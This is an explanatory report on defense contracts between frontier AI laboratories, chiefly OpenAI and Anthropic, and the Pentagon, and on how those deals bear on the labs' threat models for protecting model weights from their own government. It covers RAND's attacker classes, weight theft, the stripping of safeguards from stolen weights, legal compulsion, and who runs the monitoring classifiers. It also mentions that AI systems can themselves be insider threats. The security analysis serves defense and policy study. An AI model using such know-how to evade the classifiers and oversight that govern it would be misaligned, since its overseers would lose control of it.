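# Defense contracts with frontier AI developers since 2024 and their effect on how laboratories model threats

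## What a threat model is and how a government can reach a laboratory's models

Frontier AI laboratories are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between 2024 and 2026, the leading American ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, became suppliers to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). The Pentagon then shut Anthropic out of its work. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal these companies' models, and supplying the military ties the companies to a government with intelligence services of its own. The practical question is whether this tie changes how hard a laboratory works to keep out its home government, or how willing it is to name that government as a possible intruder.

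### Why model weights are worth stealing

Training produces a large file of numbers, the model weights, which encode what the model can do. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run or alter the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, focuses on this file because it is the product of everything spent on developing the model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which may be deducible from the structure of the weights.

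*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen research ideas. A stolen idea is useful only to a thief with the computers, data and engineers to build something from it, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that many safeguards are built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

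These attractions differ between governments. A foreign rival could catch up on years of development. A home government has less need to catch up with its own industry and can often buy access, but a copy of the weights would give it a model free of the laboratory's restrictions and monitoring.

### One laboratory with two attacker lists

A threat model is a description of what an organization wants to protect and from whom, including the attackers' abilities and the routes they could use. The organization uses it to decide where to spend money and whom to trust.

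Suppose a laboratory in California has one valuable model and is choosing between two lists of attackers to plan for. The shorter list contains criminal gangs, disloyal employees and foreign intelligence services. The longer list adds the US government. With either list, the laboratory would spend most of its security budget on encrypting the weights, keeping them on few machines and requiring two people to approve any copy, but the choice would affect whose help it accepts.

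- Staff vetting. Under the shorter list, the laboratory gladly lets federal agencies check its senior staff, and a former intelligence officer looks like a safe hire. Under the longer list, the same hire could be what RAND terms candidate placement, in which a capable adversary trains people and helps them into sensitive jobs.
- Equipment. Under the shorter list, approval by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, is a reason to buy an encryption device. Under the longer list the laboratory wants an independent review as well, since RAND records allegations that the NSA placed a backdoor in a random number generator that security products relied on.
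- Software flaws. A laboratory with the shorter list reports a newly found flaw to the government without a second thought. With the longer list it has to consider that the government runs a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for its own use.
- Emergency access. Some companies give people in their legal or compliance departments a way around the normal controls. That is a weak point against any attacker, and under the longer list the laboratory must also ask which official could call on those people.

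The closest public equivalent of such a document for the whole industry is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose participants include laboratory security engineers, government specialists and data center operators. Its threat model, which names no country, sets out the assets (weights, research software, and the data going into and coming out of models), the attackers (the top-priority operations of "the world's most cyber-capable institutions") and the routes of attack, from insiders to compromised suppliers.

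The remedies, however, rely heavily on the US government. The draft takes its building rules from the US standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets and its rule on paired encryption devices from the NSA. It also warns that private vetting of staff may be inadequate and that laboratories may need government involvement, possibly through classified contracts. A laboratory that took this advice would give its home government a role in hiring to protect itself from foreign governments. The related *SL5 Control Catalog* allows users to add assumptions to the baseline, but the two it names so far, that an AI system may itself be an insider threat and that construction firms should be distrusted, do not concern the home government.

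### RAND's five classes of attacker

Much of the field describes attackers and defenses on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024 after interviewing about thirty security and AI specialists. The scale has five "operational capacity" classes (OC1 to OC5), defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level should stop attackers in the class with the same number. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

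| Class | Size of one operation | Who might mount it | Sample measures at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider threat program, several people to authorize sensitive access |
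| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

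The higher classes and levels deserve less confidence than the lower ones. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

Laboratories nonetheless tie public commitments to RAND's security scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which sets security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could greatly help cyberattacks. The same framework acknowledges that such models might interest well-resourced state actors, who belong two or three classes higher on the scale.

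RAND assigns no country to any class of attacker on its scale, but the evidence it cites puts the United States in the top class. To show how large the operations of highly resourced states can be, RAND first cites American figures: 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, and a Pentagon budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. It then gives figures for China and North Korea. Its appendix of past attacks includes the CIA's secret co-ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave the agency access to the secrets of dozens of countries. The appendix also lists a flaw in Microsoft's file-sharing software that the NSA reportedly found years before the public did.

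RAND's report leaves out the American government as an attacker on an American laboratory. RAND states that most of its analysis of state actors "assumes an attempt by a foreign nation" to take weights covertly. It then warns that organizations will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil, but it does not name those countries. The report's few cases of American authorities acting at home involve legal authority more than stealth: border officers who pressed a NASA employee to let them search his work phone, and Carnivore, an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic under court authorization.

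### Intrusion, compulsion and contractual access

Those domestic cases suggest a distinction, which the scale does not make, between three ways a government can gain access. It can break in (intrusion), use legal force (compulsion), or rely on terms that the laboratory agreed to (contractual access). RAND puts part of this under one heading, "organizationally approved access", which covers executives who cooperate for payment, and gives court-authorized Carnivore as the example. The difference matters to a supplier because defying a valid order breaks the law, whereas turning down a payment means losing revenue.

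A defense against intrusion by the strongest foreign agency also works against a domestic one. Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated networks and layered controls slow an American team as much as a Chinese one. But a domestic agency starts with advantages. RAND already counts legal cover and the interception of communications among the resources of its top two classes of attacker, and a state has more of both on its own territory than elsewhere. It may also be able to act through the laboratory's suppliers. RAND notes that governments can require companies by law, or persuade them by secret agreement, to weaken what they sell. Hardening therefore probably adds less difficulty to a domestic break-in than to a foreign one.

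Security controls do little against legal compulsion, because the laboratory's own staff carry out the order with their own credentials and every control works as designed. SL5 calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", meaning that there is no backup route to the encryption keys. A messaging company can use a similar design to make itself unable to read its customers' messages, and so unable to hand them over. A laboratory cannot do the same with its weights because it has to run the model to stay in business, and a court can order it to use the access it has. Rules that require several people to approve a copy also mean that more employees learn of a secret order, and one of them may press for a legal challenge. The laboratory's lawyers would then have to contest the order under whatever statute the government has invoked.

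A government can gain access to a laboratory's models through a contract, without an attack or an order. RAND lists "on-premises deployment", where a separate organization runs the model independently, among the settings in which weights need protection. A contract that provides for this puts the weights outside the laboratory's own defenses by agreement. Other contracts give the customer only an interface, and the weights stay on machines that the laboratory or its cloud partner controls. In both arrangements, the wording of the contract determines what the government may do, and spending more on encryption does not change those terms.

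### Hardening and naming

A laboratory might respond to a possible threat from its home government in two ways that are easy to confuse. Hardening means adopting security measures that make an attack more difficult, whoever the attacker is. Naming means saying publicly that a particular government is a possible attacker. The SL5 draft is an example of hardening without naming. Any intelligence service would find it very difficult to steal from a laboratory that met the draft's standard, but the draft does not name any particular government as a threat. A laboratory could also add the US government to its published list of possible attackers without changing its security measures.

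A laboratory's security measures also don't show why it adopted them. RAND's SL3 benchmark refers to the top level of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking its suppliers' security. Its SL4 benchmark refers to the strictest baseline of FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services for government use. A laboratory that tightens its security to win a contract therefore works toward the same benchmarks as one that fears spies. Advocates of stronger security can also present it as a service to the state. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national program to protect "America's strategic AI assets" and treats the US government as a beneficiary.

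A laboratory's public silence about its own government is weak evidence that it has not considered that government as a threat. RAND accepts that companies hold information about their threat models that they cannot responsibly publish, so a laboratory may plan for threats from its own government in private. Public documents can still show whether a laboratory names that government and whether the wording changes after a contract.

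### The terms of a military purchase

A few purchasing terms determine what a contract is worth and what it lets the Pentagon do.

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. It does not guarantee payment, and actual orders can total far less, so the reported ceiling may overstate how much a supplier stands to lose.

An other transaction agreement is a contract for research or prototypes that Congress allows the Pentagon to sign outside most ordinary procurement rules. The parties negotiate many terms that a standard contract would fix, such as rights in data and intellectual property. One can therefore infer little about the access a laboratory granted from the fact that it signed such an agreement.

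The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level (IL). The highest, IL6, covers information up to Secret. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, IL6 starts from FedRAMP's High baseline and adds controls for national security and classified systems. The SL5 drafters use IL6 as a starting point.

A laboratory's usage policy sets rules for what customers may do with its models, and it can forbid legal uses. Under an "all lawful uses" contract term, the Pentagon may use a model for anything the law permits, so a prohibition that exists only in the usage policy no longer binds the military. The limits then depend on the law and, initially, on how the government's own lawyers interpret it.

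### Four questions for each case

We need to ask the same four questions about each laboratory to establish whether a contract changed its stance toward its home government.

1. What access did the government gain? The answer separates an interface from a copy of the weights, and a right under contract from a power that the government held anyway.
2. What changed in the laboratory's security documents? Dates matter here, because a measure that was already under way before the contract cannot be its effect.
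3. What did the laboratory say about its government? Criticism of a policy or a contract term is a different thing from naming the government as a possible intruder.
4. How much money was at stake? The useful comparison is between the sums actually ordered or lost and the laboratory's other revenue, with the contract ceiling as an upper bound.

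## OpenAI from a ban on military use to classified work

Until January 2024, OpenAI barred customers from using its models for military work. By August 2025, one of its models was running on a classified computer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and in February 2026 the company agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. The laboratory received the model weights, while the Pentagon uses a service that OpenAI runs.

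### The usage policy of January 2024

Before 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The policy that replaced it that day no longer mentioned the military. It barred customers from using the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed the same week in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2025), OpenAI describes the revision only as clearer and more specific to each service.

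The new wording kept OpenAI's ban on weapons development, but some later accounts overstate the change. The Washington Times (2025), for example, wrote that OpenAI had erased that ban too.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and he declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He then cited a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller statement published in Army Technology, OpenAI said that the tools would protect open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that the word "military" in the old policy had left it unclear whether the company could do such work. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" in an interview that NBC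 San Diego reported.

The DARPA project explains why OpenAI wanted some change, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have been enough for that project. Deleting the ban on military use allowed any military work that did not involve harm or weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new text emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law", whereas the old text had clearly prohibited military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected the narrower wording to permit support for military operations as long as it did not involve developing a weapon in the strict sense.

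OpenAI's old ban on military use may not have kept the Pentagon from using its models. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarizes a Wired report that the Pentagon had been testing them since 2023 through Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its technology. Wired relied on unnamed sources, but if they are right, a laboratory's published ban does not reliably show who can use its models when a partner also sells them.

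### The October 2024 statement and the Anduril agreement

Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that the company was by then looking for defense customers. A week later, on the day the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) explained how it would choose them. It already worked with DARPA, and with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience, and it suggested logistics, translation and studying civilian harm as further uses. It kept its ban on developing weapons. Its own policy and national security teams would review each proposal, so the decision remained entirely within the company.

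The first large test of these rules came on 4 December 2024, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American defense technology company. The press release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), describes a plan to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone attacks. The models would quickly combine incoming information so that human operators could detect, assess and respond to aerial threats. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described anti-drone systems as the initial focus. OpenAI set a firmer limit, saying the work would only improve systems that defend American soldiers against drones, according to the Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*.

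The press release is broader than that, because it includes "legacy manned platforms", meaning aircraft with people in them, among the threats that American forces face. Within hours, OpenAI employees were raising concerns on an internal forum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. They asked how the company would stop the technology from being used against manned aircraft, and one accused it of playing down what it means to work with a weapons maker. Others supported the deal. Executives replied that the project was purely defensive and that elected governments needed the technology because authoritarian states would pursue it anyway.

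This reply defends the partnership's purpose but does not explain how the partnership would be kept to it. The press release promises "robust oversight" but does not describe it. It also does not specify whose computers would run the trained models, so readers cannot tell whether Anduril or the military would receive a copy of the weights.

### Model weights at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use by scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and belongs to the Department of Energy.

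OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025. Its staff arrived with armed security and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Joshua Keating, who visited the site for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). By August, the laboratory had announced that o3 was running on a classified network, where scientists would use it to study subjects including how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

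The weights therefore sit on a government system with no connection to the wider internet. Neither the Los Alamos announcement nor OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), which confirms the deployment, specifies who may copy, alter or delete them. The physical arrangement favors the government because OpenAI cannot monitor or switch off the model remotely. Any control OpenAI keeps must come from its own staff on site, locks built into the software or contract terms, and neither announcement describes any of these.

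This is an on-premises deployment in RAND's sense. The guards and briefcases protected the file from outsiders while OpenAI delivered it to its own government. An agency that wanted to run o3 without OpenAI's supervision would have less reason to break into OpenAI's data centers, since another part of the same government already has a copy. However, the agency might have no legal right to that copy. o3 also dates from 2025, and to get a newer model's weights the government would have to negotiate again, use legal force or break in.

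The work at Los Alamos is also hard to reconcile with the surviving ban on weapons development. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI tools might help design a less reactive high explosive and make parts of the nuclear deterrent cheaper to manufacture. In its account of the deployment, OpenAI refers to "complex scientific and national research challenges" but does not mention weapons or explain how such work would fit its usage policy.

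### Former officials at OpenAI

As OpenAI opened up to government work, it also brought in people with national security experience. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined its board in June 2024. Katrina Mulligan joined the company the same year. She had worked with the Army and, earlier, at the Justice Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council. "Part of doing it safely and responsibly means we have to partner with government," she told a conference in 2025, according to The Washington Times.

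One can read these appointments as a way to acquire expertise. Few people outside the intelligence services have seen an operation of RAND's highest class, OC5, from the inside, but a former NSA director has. He can tell a board whether its defenses would slow down a foreign intelligence service, and he may persuade it to pay for better ones.

The same appointments can look like a conflict of interest. A board helps decide which risks a company takes seriously, and a director who spent years at the NSA may find it hard to regard the agency as a threat or to be suspicious of its requests. Former intelligence officials also remain under a duty of secrecy, so Nakasone could not warn OpenAI about a method the NSA still uses, even if he wanted to.

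Both readings can be true, since OpenAI may now be harder for China to steal from yet no more inclined than before to plan defenses against the NSA. Both people joined openly after well-known careers, so their appointments do not resemble the planting of recruits that RAND calls candidate placement. Only internal records could show whether either of them influenced OpenAI's list of possible attackers.

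### The classified agreement of February 2026

OpenAI already supplied the Pentagon directly under a 2025 contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 it agreed to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that the Pentagon asked to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic was resisting the same demand.

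OpenAI then negotiated with the government over classified systems. Ninety-six OpenAI employees signed an open letter, reported by Gizmodo, urging their leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised in a memo to seek "red lines" against such uses, according to *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying*. He then told staff at a meeting that the government was willing to write red lines into the contract. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that OpenAI would control the safeguards and choose which models to deploy, and that the government would not force it to make a model perform a task the model had refused.

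OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, quotes parts of the contract, including the main clause, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The table compares OpenAI's three red lines with the contract wording supposed to secure them.

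| OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data | Unintended collection of Americans' data; surveillance of foreigners abroad |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Cases in which those rules do not require human control |
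| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Decisions for which the rules do not require approval |

The contract restricts use in weapons and automated decisions only where the government's own rules do, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023, but the clause on human control has no date. Other parts of the contract may settle the point.

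The wording on surveillance is also less restrictive than OpenAI's position two years earlier. In January 2024, a spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC San Diego, that the usage policy did not allow "communications surveillance". The 2026 contract allows intelligence activities that handle private information if they have a defined foreign intelligence purpose and comply with the law.

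OpenAI relies more on where the model runs than on these clauses. It supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud and does not install models on "edge" devices such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Anthropic's team had already rejected this reasoning because modern military systems blur the line between cloud and edge, according to an Atlantic report relayed by Hvylya. A drone with a working radio link, for example, could receive instructions from a model in a distant data center. Running the model in the cloud allows OpenAI to intervene, but does not by itself keep the model out of decisions about targets.

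### Amendments, protests and a resignation

Many of the legal experts consulted for *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* thought the agreement could give the government wide-ranging powers. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced the additional wording on domestic surveillance. It also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. That assurance does not appear in the two clauses OpenAI quoted. It covers the NSA as a customer and does not address whether the agency might try to break into OpenAI.

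Staff continued to argue about the deal after the amendments. The new clauses did not mention autonomous weapons, according to a CNN story carried by KQ2, and an employee told CNN that colleagues felt the company had rushed an important contract. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, asked for independent lawyers to examine the new language, according to Egypt Independent's version of the story.

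Altman defended the agreement at a staff meeting. He warned that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. The warning implies that a laboratory that refuses the Pentagon's terms may simply lose the work to a competitor with fewer limits. This gives the laboratory a reason to keep negotiating, but it also weakens its position, because the Pentagon can also see that a competitor might accept its terms.

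Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned in early March. The company responded by telling NPR that the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons" (Michigan Public, 2026). That summary is broader than the contract language OpenAI had published, which forbids using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where existing rules require human control.

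### Who runs the model and its safeguards

Under the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI operates the safeguards around the model, which it calls the safety stack. These include classifiers, programs that flag or block forbidden requests. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and use them to verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's users, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company has promised not to supply a version of the model without safety training.

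These arrangements give OpenAI far more control than it appears to have at Los Alamos, based on published accounts. It can see at least some of the use, change the filters, and stop the service by terminating the contract. Its control still depends on the government. Federal authorities grant the clearances that OpenAI's observers need and can withdraw them. The Pentagon also has a right to all lawful uses, and a classifier could block a lawful request. Altman told staff that the government would accept such a refusal, but the published clauses do not settle whose view prevails. The announcement also leaves out which company provides the cloud and who holds the encryption keys for the weights.

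OpenAI said it had not taken a classified contract earlier because it did not think its safeguards were ready. By then o3 had been on the classified network at Los Alamos for at least six months. The explanation makes sense if it refers only to the Pentagon, but OpenAI presents a cloud service and filters it can update as essential safeguards there, and both would be difficult to provide on a closed government computer.

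### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

The Pentagon agreement was still in force in July 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that cover the company's "existing work with the Department of War". The principles rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or official oversight. They do not exclude offensive military operations or work on targeting, though targeting work would receive closer review. The document's definition of human judgment allows people to decide in advance what types of target a system may engage, where and for how long, without approving each action it takes.

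The principles also concede that OpenAI's visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) went further, stating that the company does not oversee the government and should not. The company offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the public bodies responsible for that oversight. This does not contradict the February promise of independent verification, because a company can check compliance with its own contract without claiming to supervise the state. But it shifts the emphasis from OpenAI's own controls to officials whose findings OpenAI would not see.

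Through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, OpenAI gives vetted government agencies, from federal to local, versions of its models with fewer guardrails, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. OpenAI presents the program as defensive, but skill at finding software flaws also helps in breaking into networks. The program could therefore strengthen the government's ability to hack others, including the companies that supply it.

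### The four questions applied to OpenAI

If OpenAI terminated its agreement with the Pentagon, it could stop the service, but ending the Los Alamos arrangement would not by itself erase a file on a government computer. Whatever powers the government has to order a company to hand over its models do not depend on a contract.

The changes in OpenAI's statements on government work concern what customers may do. The statements of October 2024, February 2026, July 2026 and August 2026 do not describe how the company protects its model weights or from whom. OpenAI covers model security in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, so the omission is not evidence that the contracts weakened or strengthened its defenses.

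Since becoming a supplier, OpenAI has come closer to criticizing the US government, but it has not named that government as an intruder in these statements. In its July principles, OpenAI calls the United States its "home jurisdiction" and warns that powerful AI in the hands of "any government" risks concentrating power. It defines domestic mass surveillance as something a government does to its own population. These passages treat the US government as a customer that might misuse a model it obtained legitimately. The contract did not stop OpenAI from disagreeing with this customer, since it publicly opposed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk the day after reaching its own deal.

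OpenAI did not give a price when it announced the classified agreement, and the $200 million figure for the 2025 contract is a ceiling. Without knowing the value of the Pentagon's actual orders, one cannot say how much money OpenAI would lose by treating its customer as a threat.

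## Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon on classified networks

Anthropic's Claude models reached a classified system in November 2024, nine months before Los Alamos announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 on one. Anthropic had no direct contract with the Pentagon at the time, but Palantir, a data analysis company that sells mainly to government and the military, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, already had the necessary accreditations. Anthropic supplied the model and gave up most of its practical control over the copy running there.

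### Exceptions to the usage policy

Anthropic had begun to relax its rules for government some months earlier. In mid-2024 it placed two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for selected agencies. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, expose covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or warn of military activity early enough for diplomacy. Anthropic still barred them from using Claude for disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

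The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a tier in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for models that it does not expect to add substantially to the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), the version on its help site in March 2026, keeps that limit and adds domestic surveillance to the list of banned uses. It also lists what Anthropic considers when choosing agencies: the model's suitability for the task, the agency's legal powers, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and error, and the strength of independent and democratic oversight.

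The Pentagon's terms were looser than this page suggests. By January 2026, the policy its platform partners had accepted also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic may not regard an authorized military operation as "malicious", and its page gives foreign intelligence analysis only as an example of what it may allow. Even so, anyone who relied on the page would have underestimated what the military was allowed to do with Claude.

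### The partnership of November 2024

Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 7 November 2024. Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 model families. Palantir supplied its AI Platform (AIP), software that lets officials apply a model to their agency's data, and the IL6 environment where it runs. AWS supplied the underlying cloud and SageMaker, a managed service for running AI models.

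The intended users were US intelligence and defense agencies, but they got access to Claude as Palantir's customers. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the Pentagon and other agencies, dates the company's first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office to 2025. Contractors had already brought Claude into classified systems, and Anthropic cites the Palantir partnership as its example. Anthropic's direct customer in 2024 was therefore probably Palantir, although the companies did not publish their contract. This also affected the usage policy, because the partner accepted Anthropic's terms and the military worked under the partner's contract.

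### Claude Gov and the advisory council

Anthropic then trained models for this market. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced them in June 2025, three months after the Pentagon had started using them through partner platforms. The models refuse less often when handling classified material and are better with relevant languages, intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. Anthropic said they had undergone the same safety testing as its other models.

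A home government has less reason to steal the weights if the model refuses fewer requests, since Anthropic had already removed some of the restrictions that theft would bypass. An agency that wanted to get past the two remaining restrictions, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, would still have to breach or renegotiate the contract. It would need different weights only if the model itself refused the task.

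In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its members included former NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber, former CIA deputy director David Cohen and former acting secretary of defense Patrick Shanahan. Anthropic asked the council to identify valuable government applications, deepen partnerships and support standards for responsible use. In *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, Tom's Hardware interpreted the council as a way to secure Anthropic's place in a lucrative market.

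The announced purpose supports that interpretation more than the idea of a panel on Anthropic's own defenses. A council of this kind also has less formal power than the OpenAI board that Paul Nakasone joined. But one member, Richard Fontaine, also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

### What happens to a copy of the weights

Most public evidence about custody comes from the lawsuit, especially a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little control it had, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage its models. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government did not rebut the evidence and later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, although a second court still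 thought that training and possible updates gave the company influence.

The steps below combine that evidence with the companies' announcements.

1. Delivery. Anthropic provides a finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, meaning a company that contracts with the Pentagon directly. This much is documented. How the file travels is not, whereas OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos is known down to the briefcases.
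2. Testing. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for use. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. This is documented too.
3. Storage. The 2024 announcement places Claude in Palantir's IL6 environment on AWS. One can infer that the weights are on Amazon machines. Neither the announcement nor the court's account gives the location, the number of copies or the holder of the encryption keys.
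4. Administration. Because SageMaker is a managed service, Amazon's staff probably maintain the machines while Palantir's staff run the platform on top. This is an inference, as is the likelihood that ordinary users see only an interface. An administrator could have wider access.
5. Use. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring program in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the program cannot block anything. The court record documents all of this.
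6. Updates. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model as a software company would. It has to train a new one, which goes through testing and replaces the old one completely. This is documented.
7. Shutdown. Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a deployed model. In a filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said that it had no "kill switch". It can stop offering new models and engineering support, but the copy already delivered will keep working.

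The networks' isolation would explain much of this. The Pentagon's main networks for secret and top-secret information are not connected to outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. As at Los Alamos, the developer therefore cannot control the model remotely, and its engineers need the government's permission to visit the site.

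The government also controls removal. In March 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to take Anthropic's products off their systems within 180 days. The court describes the instruction as covering systems, networks and contracts. It is unclear whether anyone must erase the weights, return them or prove to Anthropic that no copy survives.

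### Insiders whom the laboratory does not vet

Anthropic already had some experience with outside custody of its models, which it offered through Amazon's ordinary cloud. On a classified network, however, the government decides who may enter the building, who may hold an account and what outsiders may learn about either. The Pentagon spent 18 months examining Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, but the published arrangements give Anthropic no way to vet the officials and contractors who look after its model.

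Keeping a copy of the model on a classified network may be a reasonable trade-off against a foreign intelligence service. The staff hold security clearances, and the network is isolated from the internet, so the copy may well be harder to steal remotely than one on a commercial server. But it is still an additional copy, and a foreign service that recruits one of the network's administrators can bypass all the defenses Anthropic has built at its own sites.

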